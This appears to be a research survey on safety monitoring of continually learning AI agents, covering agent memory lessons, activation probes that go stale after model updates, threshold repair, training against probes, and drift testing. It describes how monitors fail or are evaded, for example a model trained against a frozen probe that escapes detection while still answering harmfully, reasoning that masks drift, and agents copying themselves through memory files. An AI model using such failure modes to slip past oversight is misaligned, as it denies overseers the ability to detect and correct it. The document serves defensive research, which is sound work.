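The monitor reads the model's reasoning before the answer goes out. A classifier picks out suspicious reasoning, and a second language model then checks whether the risk is still part of the plan. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst on tools because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the program the assistant runs. It also needs the full reasoning, which Grok's developer encrypts and GPT 5.6 Luna's developer releases only in summary.

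### Lessons that displace other lessons

Text memory has its own version of the stability–plasticity dilemma. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash blocks of 50 tasks and changed the kind of task between blocks without telling the agent. They compared three ways of learning. The next table shows, in percentage points, the average gain on the tasks an agent was learning and the average loss on the others.

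| Method | How it learns | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Stores lessons and retrieves the most similar one | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| GEPA | Rewrites part of the system prompt | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | Edits its instructions, memory, skills and control code | 2.2 | 2.1 |

GEPA learned the most and also lost the most, because its rules applied to every task. After two blocks of database questions, its prompt included a rule to explore the data before answering. On later tasks that required asking the user for missing information, the agent looked things up instead, and its accuracy was 6.8 points lower than before any learning. When GEPA then learned those tasks, it shortened seven sections of database advice from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and a 4-point gain on one database eventually disappeared.

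The most worrying result for safety is that the agent learned to ask for missing information, then mostly stopped asking. At the start, it asked in about 5% of the cases that called for it. Training with Meta-Harness raised this to 60.8%. The next block contained similar requests with nothing missing, and penalised unnecessary questions. During that block, Meta-Harness replaced its rule against guessing with one to act immediately, and the rate fell to 8.5%.

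Storing lessons separately did not solve the problem. After both blocks, ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson from the wrong block for 52% of the requests with missing information. The requests in the two blocks were so alike that no similarity threshold could have separated them. The clinic's agent would have the same difficulty with duplicate scans and duplicate patient entries. The study measured task success rather than harm, but an agent that stops asking for missing information could also stop asking before it deletes something.

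### Readable and opaque updates

A 2026 sequence of posts on continual learning for language-model agents argues that, despite such problems, text is the safer place to store what an agent learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* classifies updates by whether people can understand them (readable) and whether they are limited in how far they can take an agent from the version its developer tested (bounded). People can inspect and undo readable, bounded updates, and a filter can check what the agent kept as well as what it saw. If the agent learns through opaque, unbounded changes to its weights, nobody can read what it has learned or tell whether it has begun to reinterpret its values.

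An agent's memories can be more or less readable. The next post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, discusses whether an agent stores memories in ordinary language, whether people can see how it retrieves them, whether people can detach them from the model, and whether the agent reasons openly about each one. The clinic's agent does well on storage but less well on retrieval, since the nurse can't easily see why the agent retrieved a lesson about scans.

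The post also argues that early choices may last, because companies that build their tools around readable memories will find it harder to switch to opaque ones. But competition may push companies towards opaque learning if it proves much more capable. The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that language models could ever invent whole new fields on their own, but thinks that doing so would at least require changes to their weights.

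### How a change spreads between copies

When copies of an agent share a memory, one copy's mistake can spread to the rest. If 50 clinics ran copies with a common memory, a bad lesson learned at one clinic on Monday could reach all 50 by Thursday, whereas separate memories would confine it to that clinic. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that copies will share what they learn because learning everything separately is inefficient. It also relays Alex Mallen's argument that some values are especially likely to spread. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to later copies, unlike one that only wants to tidy files.

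The post gives no measurements of such spread, but it cites an indirect case described by Adele Lopez, in which some chatbot personas persuaded users to share "seed prompts" that helped other people produce the same persona.

Text is more dangerous than weights in one respect, because it is easier to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, it can reproduce itself by giving those files to another copy of the model, without stealing any weights. The post still describes opaque shared memory as the greater danger, since a person can at least search text files for a lesson that has spread.

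### Whether reading a memory predicts behaviour

The case for text depends partly on whether a reader can tell how a memory will affect the assistant's behavior. Sometimes this is easy. Anyone checking the SEABench assistant's instructions would notice a permanent order to put full insurance numbers in all benefits paperwork.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They designed three tasks whose scoring a model could exploit, and had a language model rewrite the instructions to raise the score. Rewritten instructions that caused frequent cheating usually described it openly, and more reliably than did the reasoning of models trained by reward on the same tasks. One set of instructions told the model to confirm the suspicions of users who trusted AI advice and to dispute those of users who checked it. Removing such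 passages reduced the cheating, but the remaining phrases sometimes still caused it. The researchers also knew what to look for, because they had built the scoring flaws themselves.

Other rules look safer than they are. One SEABench assistant wrote that its reports must cite exact files and record numbers and say "NOT FOUND" where data were missing. Das and colleagues attribute the invented record numbers, times and network addresses in a later security review to this demand for exact details, although the rule looks like a safeguard against making things up. *The Memory Trap* (2026) also reports that narrow-looking notes still cause unsafe actions.

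An agent may not use what a note says. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, 2026) tampered with the memories of four kinds of agent. Removing or replacing full records of past tasks usually made the agents do worse. But scrambling short written lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols, often made little difference. In one system that stored only short lessons, agents did almost as well with a meaningless lesson as with a real one, but worse with none. Larger models showed the same pattern.

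This seems to conflict with the finding that harmless memories make agents less safe. In that study, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and harmful compliance stayed close to its original level. Their test rules out prompt length as the main cause, but it doesn't show that the agents followed the lessons' exact meaning. A record of past successes might be enough to make an agent more ready to act. Testing the same harmful requests with scrambled lessons would help settle this.

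An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring an accurate note. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can recall a user's pollen allergy but doesn't consider it when planning a spring outing. Someone who saw the allergy in the memory file would wrongly expect the agent to take it into account.

Reading alone is therefore a weak safety check. The stronger advantage of text is that a developer can delete one lesson, run the same task several times with and without it, and compare the results. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that testing lessons before saving them can expose unsafe ones, and that narrowing their scope can repair some. At the clinic, a developer would change Monday's lesson to "skip confirmation for temporary scans only" and try it on a dummy patient record.

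Deleting a bad lesson may not be enough, because any lessons the agent has since based on it will remain, as will any versions saved by other copies of the agent.

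## Why monitors that read a model's activations fail after updates

Models that have stopped refusing harmful requests often still represent them as harmful. A monitor that reads the activations could therefore flag these requests even when the model no longer refuses them. But an update that changes a model's behaviour also changes its activations, and the monitor was fitted to the old ones. A monitor is stale when its original probe and threshold no longer work because the model has changed.

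Suppose the maker of the household robot adds a monitor that stops the arm whenever a probe's score for "person nearby" reaches a threshold. If an update raises all the scores, the robot will stop for coat stands, and Brenda will complain. If it lowers them instead, the robot may fail to stop for Brian, and the only warning will be that the monitor has stopped triggering.

### How a shift in scores breaks an alarm

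A linear probe gives each request *x* the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

where *h*(*x*) holds the activations at one layer, and the developer fits the weights *w* and the offset *b* on labelled requests. The frozen threshold *T* is the score that only 1% of a separate set of harmless requests reach. That share is the false-positive rate.

Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If harmful requests follow the same curve around an average of 2, the monitor catches 37% of them. The table shows what happens if an update moves every score by the same amount.

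| | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Every score rises by 1.3 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.92 |

The AUC (AUROC in many papers) depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when they all shift by the same amount. A developer who checked only the AUC would not notice either failure. In the first case, a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would go from 1,000 false alarms a day to 15,000. In the second, it would miss nearly half of the harmful requests it used to catch.

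Strict thresholds are especially sensitive because they sit in the thin tail of the curve, where a small shift multiplies the number of requests above them. If a threshold flagged 5% of harmless requests, the same rise of 1.3 would increase that rate about sevenfold instead of fifteenfold. The looser monitor would still flag more harmless requests after the rise, over a third of them.

### Fine-tuning can also damage the ranking

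An update can also make the probe worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which does lower the AUC. Duan measured this damage for four concepts in two models after 12 kinds of update. The 2,520 tests covered six layers and five versions of each probe. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and a probe that ended below 0.70 as unusable.

Some of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Depending on the method, quantization caused a big drop in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests, and it never made a probe unusable. Fine-tuning caused big drops far more often, in 43% of tests with LoRA adapters and 54% with adapters trained on an already quantized model. It left the probe unusable in about one test in seven.

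Duan also merged the adapters into the model's weights, and almost exactly the same probes failed. So the change in the weights causes the failures, whether the operator serves the adapters merged or separately. Quantization probably does less damage because it is designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it.

The next table gives the results by concept. The last column shows the typical percentage-point change in the share of positive examples a probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

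| Concept | Typical change in AUC | Tests with a big drop | Tests that left the probe unusable | Change in share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 |
| High stakes | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 |
| Harmfulness | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 |
| Privacy | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 |

These figures include the quantized models, so they understate how often fine-tuning causes big drops. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 big drops. Among the fine-tuned models alone, at least 82% of the privacy tests and at most 12% of the refusal tests must have shown a big drop.

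Duan suggests that privacy probes are fragile because they detect a narrow detail in otherwise similar text. Some of the updates also trained the models to handle personal information differently, which may have changed the activations the probes read. The privacy probes also started with the lowest AUC, so a smaller drop was enough to make them unusable.

There is less independent evidence than there are tests, because the five versions of each probe shared most of their training data and the merged adapters nearly duplicated the separate ones. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is too large for this overlap to matter, but the order of the four concepts comes from only two models and could differ in others.

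### Repairing the probe

Most of the signal that the old probes lost was still in the updated models. In 42 of the tests, Duan fitted new probes to these models, and the new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. This is what to expect if an update moves a concept without erasing it.

Fitting a new probe takes labelled examples, which may be scarce for a concept such as privacy. Duan's cheaper repair needs none. The developer runs the same unlabelled requests through the old and the new model, then fits a map *A* that turns each new activation back into something close to the old one. The old probe reads the result:

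$$s(x) = w \cdot A\,h_{\text{new}}(x) + b$$

In the earlier example with two activations, an update turned a concept's direction by about 37 degrees. The map would turn it back, and the old probe would again measure the full distance between the two groups.

Duan tried this in 216 tests, of which 111 had a stale probe, and the method repaired all 111. The privacy probes, for example, returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of requests made the probes much worse, so the method depends on matching each request with itself. The standard for success was low, though, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought it above 0.70. The developer also has to keep the old model, or its activations on a stored set of requests.

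Duan's predictor could partly identify which probes would fail, from information available before anyone tested the updated model. For a type of update it had never seen, its ranking of the probes correlated at 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for averages of past results. For a model it had never seen, it was hardly better than the averages. The predictions could help a developer decide which monitors to check first, but the developer would still need to check all of them.

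### When the ranking holds and the alarm fails

Shire and Kim measured how model updates change probes' false-positive rates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests on one public model, then ran the same probe and threshold on its successor. Their 18 main tests covered 16 updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, was almost the same as in the worked example. Yet the AUC never moved by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

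The table shows six of the tests. The first four used one collection of requests and the last two used another, so the shares caught are comparable only within each group.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful requests caught: before | After | AUC: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat version | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
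| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base versions | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat version | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of chat training | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

(The first multiplier is 17.4, not 15, because Shire and Kim averaged the ratio over many random splits of the harmless requests.)

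In all 10 tests where false alarms at least doubled, the monitor also caught more harmful requests. An operator who tracked only how many harmful requests it caught would think the monitor had improved. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Before the first update in the table, reviewers would read about 26 flagged requests for each harmful one they found. After the update, they would read about 192 and might well start to ignore the alarm.

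After the update to Mistral's chat model, the monitor instead raised about a twentieth as many false alarms and caught half as much harm. An operator would probably welcome the drop in alarms. This happened in only one of the 18 tests, so it shows that an update can make a monitor raise fewer alarms and miss more harm, but not how often that happens.

Updates to a system already in use may do less damage than the total suggests. False alarms at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, most of which compared a base model, trained only on raw text, with its chat version. The false alarm rate doubled in two of the other nine tests and fell sharply in one. Most of those nine started from a model that already had chat training. Four later training steps in two chat models changed the rate by less than a quarter. However, the researchers also formatted the requests differently in the two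 groups of tests, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

Even a short fine-tuning run can greatly raise a monitor's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim trained the base Mistral model for just 25 steps, either on ordinary instructions from Alpaca or on a public collection of safety examples. At the worst-affected layer, the false-positive rate rose to 1.6 times its target after Alpaca and to 21 times its target after the safety examples. An update meant to make a model safer can therefore break its monitor. They did only one training run of each kind, but the gap between the two datasets persisted with longer training.

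The way the activations moved may explain this. If an update moves every activation vector by the same amount *d*, every score moves by *w*·*d*, so only the part of the movement along the probe's direction affects the score. At the layer the probe used, training on the safety examples moved the average harmless request by about 51 units, where one unit is a standard deviation of a single activation. This movement was nearly at right angles to the probe's direction (cosine 0.04), but it was large enough to shift the average request about 2 units towards the harmful side. The Alpaca training moved requests by 29 units, with almost none of that along the probe's direction.

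For the same reason, an overall comparison of the old and new activations is a poor way to tell whether a monitor still works. When Llama-3 was updated to Llama-3.1, a standard measure of similarity never fell below 0.99 out of 1 at any layer, yet the false alarm rate tripled.

### Checking and resetting the threshold

An operator can detect this failure without any new labels by keeping the harmless requests that set the threshold and scoring them again after each update. Shire and Kim's check uses only the average μ and standard deviation σ of those scores. It treats them as a bell curve and estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

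$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_{\text{new}})/\sigma_{\text{new}}\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_{\text{old}})/\sigma_{\text{old}}\big)}$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The check flags the monitor if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, a rise of 1.3 gives a *G* of about 15.

The formula includes the standard deviation because updates often spread the scores out or squeeze them together. If every score rose by 0.5, the example's false-positive rate would go from 1% to 3.4%. If the standard deviation also grew by a fifth, the rate would reach 6.4%. The average and standard deviation together explained the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 17 of the 22 combinations of update and layer where the rate clearly changed, compared with 9 for the average alone.

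Shire and Kim tried the check on 156 combinations of update and layer. It flagged 92% of the combinations in which the monitor's false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the rest. A check based on Duan's criteria for the AUC flagged only 2% of the first group. A standard statistical test for any change in the scores flagged 97% of that group, but also nearly half of the rest. Counting how many stored requests now reached the threshold worked about as well as the formula, so an operator has little reason to use anything more complicated.

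The operator should compare the current rate of false alarms with the rate they originally set, not with last week's. Suppose each weekly update to the household robot raised every score by 0.1. The rate of false alarms would never grow by more than about a third in a week, so a check for a doubling since the previous version would never fire. But after thirteen weeks the rate would have risen from 1% to 15%.

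The repair is to choose a new threshold that flags 1% of the stored requests on the updated model. In the worked example, the threshold would move from 2.33 to 3.63, restoring both original rates. In Shire and Kim's nine tests of this repair on real models, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%. But the reset doesn't guarantee the old level of detection. On Mistral's base model, the monitor caught 39.6% of harmful requests before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

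The stored requests have to resemble the ones the monitor sees in use. Live traffic could replace them and is always current, but nobody knows which of its requests are harmful. One method that uses live traffic keeps the threshold at the same rank among recent scores, so the monitor always flags roughly the same share of requests. If the share of harmful requests then rises from 1% to 5%, they make up most of what the monitor can flag, and the threshold rises. When Shire and Kim simulated such an increase, the monitors caught only 20% to 32% of harmful requests.

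Duan's map does not reliably fix the threshold either. Shire and Kim fitted two versions of it in 27 cases, including their own fine-tuned models. Both versions preserved the AUC, but the false-positive rate still missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with the more flexible version and in 13 with the version limited to rotations. An operator who repairs a probe this way still has to check the threshold.

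### Why the two studies report different damage

Duan often found large falls in AUC after fine-tuning, but Shire and Kim found none in their main tests. Duan fine-tuned two models with small adapters, while most of Shire and Kim's updates were public releases. This difference in updates can't fully explain the results, because Shire and Kim's own adapters typically lowered the AUC by only about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's tests.

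The probes also read the models differently. Duan's probes read a single position at the end of the formatted prompt, at six fixed layers. Shire and Kim averaged the activations over many positions and used the layer that worked best before the update. When they tried the final position in some of their tests, one AUC fell by 0.048, which is close to Duan's standard for a big drop and about eight times the largest change in their main results. A model's decision to refuse also seems to form at the final position, so fine-tuning may disturb the activations there more. But Shire and Kim chose the layers again for this comparison, and they consider the difference between the studies unexplained.

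A third study found that probes ranked requests about as well after large internal changes to the model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then ran them on each model's chat version and on a reasoning version trained on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on the original set of requests changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

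If a direction turns by an angle θ, the distance between the groups measured along the old direction is cos θ of the full distance. At 35 degrees, that is still 82%. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation. Like Shire and Kim, Tsatsos averaged over several positions and picked the best layer.

Tsatsos concludes that developers can reuse such probes, but the evidence is mostly about how well they rank requests. On a second set of requests, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. A classifier given only the text of the requests came within 0.03 AUC of one of the probes on that set. The probes are therefore partly detecting alarming language, and that kind of signal could survive an update better than a finer judgement of harm would.

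The results are compatible because they measure different things. Duan's benchmark measures whether harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, while Shire and Kim's tests measure whether the alarm still goes off as often as the operator intended. A fall in AUC means the probe has become worse at ranking requests, but an unchanged AUC does not mean the alarm is working. Some probes that Duan counted as healthy, including those on quantized models, may therefore have had badly misplaced thresholds. The low failure rate on quantized models applies only to the ranking.

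### Probes built to survive updates

Instead of repairing a probe after each update, a developer could make it depend less on the exact activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each request by how it compares with a fixed set of example requests, called anchors. For anchors *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, the probe reads the list

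$$r(x) = \big[\,\angle(g(x), g(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \angle(g(x), g(a_k))\,\big]$$

where *g* joins the activations from several layers into one long vector and ∠ is the angle between two such vectors. Angles ignore length, so an update that made all the activations 20% larger would change an ordinary probe's scores but leave this list the same.

Bakker and Louizos fitted probes to two Qwen models, trained the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, and reran the original probes. The table gives the range of average drops in AUC.

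| Probe | Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.048 to 0.081 |
| Anchored, one layer | 0.040 to 0.074 | 0.065 to 0.130 |
| Anchored, six layers together | 0.033 to 0.042 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

The anchored probes that read six layers together clearly lasted best, but the ordinary probes in this comparison read only one layer each. Much of the benefit may come from combining layers, since anchors alone made results worse in the larger model.

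A second reason to doubt that the anchors explain the result is that Bakker and Louizos tried recomputing them on the updated model, and it did not reliably help. For the probes that read six layers, it was sometimes worse than keeping the old anchor activations. If an update rotated all activations together, recomputing the anchors would cancel the rotation exactly.

These tests were scored by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is unclear whether an anchored monitor would keep its false-positive rate. When anchored probes were moved between entirely different models, performance fell more at a fixed false-positive rate of 10% than the AUC suggested. An operator would still need to keep a set of harmless requests for checking the threshold.

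Larger probes that combine many layers can keep working through much more training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that reads every layer of a model and predicts whether the model will solve a given task. When trained on an early checkpoint of OLMo-3, the network had an AUC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final one, more than a million training steps later. A linear probe barely beat chance at the same prediction. The network predicts task success rather than a safety concept, and its AUC is too low for a strict alarm, but the result shows that a probe need not decay just because the weights keep changing.

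### When the monitor also supplies the training signal

A developer could train a model to avoid setting off its monitor, for example by adding a penalty whenever the probe's score is high. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with probes for harmfulness. When the probe was frozen, the penalty fell to zero by the end of training, but the models still gave harmful answers. Training had moved their activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary without changing what they did, so the probe no longer flagged those answers.

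Refitting the probe throughout training worked much better. Harmful answers became much less common, although the models often gave evasive or garbled replies instead of refusing. New probes fitted after training still detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the original level. Harmfulness remained readable in both cases, but a frozen probe used to train the model could no longer serve as an independent check on it.

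## How to test a model that keeps changing

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, point out that the usual safety tests before release rely on two assumptions. The model must respond to the same input in the same way over time, and it must do so for every user. Learning breaks the first assumption, and learning separately from each user breaks the second as well. In the paper's notation, a system draws its output *y* from

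$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

where *x* is the input and *z* is the system's internal state, such as its weights and memories, after turn *t* of session *s*. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so a test result stays valid. In a learning system the result applies only to the state at the time of the test.

One remedy is to test every new version, as Cursor does with its coding model. Whether this is practical depends on three questions that Chan asks in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*: how many models there will be, how often they will update and how large the updates will be. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. Testing each version with 500 prompts would mean generating and judging 360 million answers a day. In another scenario, half of the world's adults have an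 assistant that keeps learning about their lives. Testing each assistant would be expensive and could expose private information.

The imagined household robot is easier to test because it has one model and one update a week. Its maker could test every version but might still miss a slow change.

### A drift that no single update reveals

Suppose the robot complies with 2% of harmful requests at release, and each weekly update adds 0.2 percentage points. The maker gives every version 500 harmful test prompts. On average, the original complies with 10 of them and the next version with 11. To judge such a difference, the maker needs its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance:

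$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n* is the number of prompts given to each version. A difference usually counts as detectable if it is more than about two standard errors.

| Versions compared | True difference, in points | Standard error, in points | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and update 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
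| Update 19 and update 20 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Original and update 11 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Original and update 20 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

After 20 updates, the robot complies with 6% of harmful requests, three times the original rate, even though no version differs detectably from the one before. To detect a single step from 2% to 2.2% four times out of five, the maker would need about 80,000 prompts per version. Comparing each version with the original requires no extra prompts and would typically reveal the drift after about 11 updates. Fitting a trend line through all the results so far would reveal it after about 8, because it uses more of the data. A trend line is less suited to detecting a sudden change, such as the GPT-4o update that flattered users, so the maker should also compare each version with the original.

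The maker should keep the original model as well as its score. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that an unchanged model's scores could differ by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as much as the model in the example drifts in 15 weeks. Running the original beside each new version removes this difference and lets the maker introduce new prompts without losing the fixed reference.

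### False alarms and overused tests

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a test has a 5% chance of flagging a model that hasn't changed, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If all 20 compare a new version with the same single test of the original, the chance falls to about 40%. But the false alarms then tend to cluster, because one unusually good score for the original makes many later versions look worse.

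Kaplan checked for false alarms by collecting two independent sets of answers from each of 40 model set-ups, so any difference between the two sets had to be due to chance. In one group of questions, 2 of the 40 differences were statistically significant, the number expected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Keeping the sensitive test and following any alarm with a larger test, which runs fresh prompts on both the new version and the original, is better than making every test stricter. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% over 20 tests, the maker would have to limit each test to a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Each difference would then have to exceed about three standard errors instead of two, and the chance of detecting the drift at update 20 would fall from about 90% to 59%.

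A model can also adapt to tests that the maker uses repeatedly. Chan warns of this, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that a model that learns from every interaction will also learn from being tested. This can happen even if the test prompts never enter the training data. If the maker rejects every version that fails and trains another, the maker will eventually find one that does well on those 500 prompts, perhaps by luck. The maker therefore needs a second set of prompts that it never uses to train models or choose between them.

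### Changes that reasoning can hide

Even a precise test can miss a change if the model runs with different settings in the test and in use. Kaplan's study gives an example. It measures disposition, Kaplan's term for a model's stable behavioral tendencies. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether a model turns down money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. A second set of the same size tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third set contains 35 harmful requests.

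Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share that had subtly harmful answers. All versions had the same amount of training, so comparing them with the version trained only on correct answers isolates the effect of the harmful ones. Kaplan tested each version with and without written reasoning before its answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers to 240 new medical questions, and the change in how often the model turned down things it didn't need.

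| Share of harmful answers in training | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Change in turning things down, reasoning on (points) | 0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in turning things down, reasoning off (points) | 0 | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

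A developer could train the model on data in which 75% of the answers were harmful, test it with reasoning on, and find almost nothing wrong. With reasoning off, the same trained model gave harmful medical answers 42% of the time. The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic classifier recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

Training had made the model's direct answers much worse, but a little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment with the 75% version, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift on the first set of questions from 20.9 to 4.7 points. The model didn't seem to be plotting in its reasoning and then giving a respectable answer, a pattern that appeared in fewer than 2% of the replies Kaplan checked. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they probably changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also have let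 the model's earlier safety training take effect.

A test of visible behaviour therefore applies only to the settings in which it ran. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. If the household robot reasons during its safety tests but reacts without reasoning when someone steps in front of it, the tests may measure the wrong behaviour.

Harmless training on correct medical advice alone had a similar hidden effect. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the original model's. With reasoning on, it was 9 points lower, which could be due to chance. Kaplan hadn't planned this comparison, and it used only the 35 harmful requests. The smallest change that set could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points. If harmful compliance changed by 0.2 points a week, it would take between one and just over two years to change that much.

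An average score can also hide a large change in one behaviour. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the model trained on harmful answers scored 2.6 points lower overall, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But its score for turning down things it didn't need fell by about 18 points.

The study used one round of deliberately harmful training for each version, so it doesn't show how fast ordinary updates would cause such changes. Its questions also look like test questions, which would be a problem for any model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

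### Tracking traits inside the model

A developer with access to a model's activations can look for changes that don't appear in its answers. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to detect emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on bad answers. It tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

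For each trait, they give the original model 30 questions under five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives the trait's direction. During fine-tuning, they run 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measure how far its average activations have moved along each direction:

$$\Delta s_i = (\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d_i$$

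Here *h̄*₀ is the average before training, *h̄*ₖ is the average at checkpoint *k*, and *d*ᵢ is the direction for trait *i*, scaled to length 1. This gives seven numbers per checkpoint. A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs uses these numbers to predict how often the checkpoint will give misaligned answers. The monitor flags the checkpoint if the predicted rate is above 6%.

The researchers tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three held-out training sets. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUC of 0.989. A monitor that used only the total movement of the activations missed 24% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one that used seven random directions missed 43.9%.

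The traits also helped to separate harmful from harmless training. In another test, the researchers trained the models to answer the same questions about extreme sports with either dangerous or sensible advice. In Llama, the sensible advice moved the seven readings 72% as far as the dangerous advice did, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

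Kaplan used the same research code and found a weakness in reading one trait at a time. Training Qwen on correct medical advice greatly shifted its power-seeking reading, and making the advice harmful added only about half that amount. So a developer couldn't tell from a large change in that reading whether the training had done harm. The extreme-sports test suggests that the combined pattern of all seven traits may work better, but Kaplan didn't test the full monitor.

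The monitor gives little advance warning. In 24 training runs in which the model became dangerous, it detected the danger at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test in 16, earlier in four and later in four. Because it takes little compute, it is mainly useful for deciding when a full behavioural test is worth running.

It can also fail badly outside the conditions for which the researchers calibrated it:

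- When training changed all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.
- On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the version fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on that model's own training runs reduced the misses to 16.4%.
- When a model was already misaligned at the start of training, the monitor failed, and recalibration didn't make it reliable.

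The last failure matters most for continual learning, because each update starts from the result of the previous one. If the monitor misses a harmful change in week three, it may be unreliable from week four onwards. The researchers adapted it to much longer training runs by adding a long harmless run to its calibration data, and this version missed none of the dangerous runs. But they didn't test it on a series of different updates.

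The monitor also needs examples of danger to learn from. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers left out all the harmful-advice sets, and 68% when they left out the dangerous extreme-sports set as well.

### A test set for the edges of a concept

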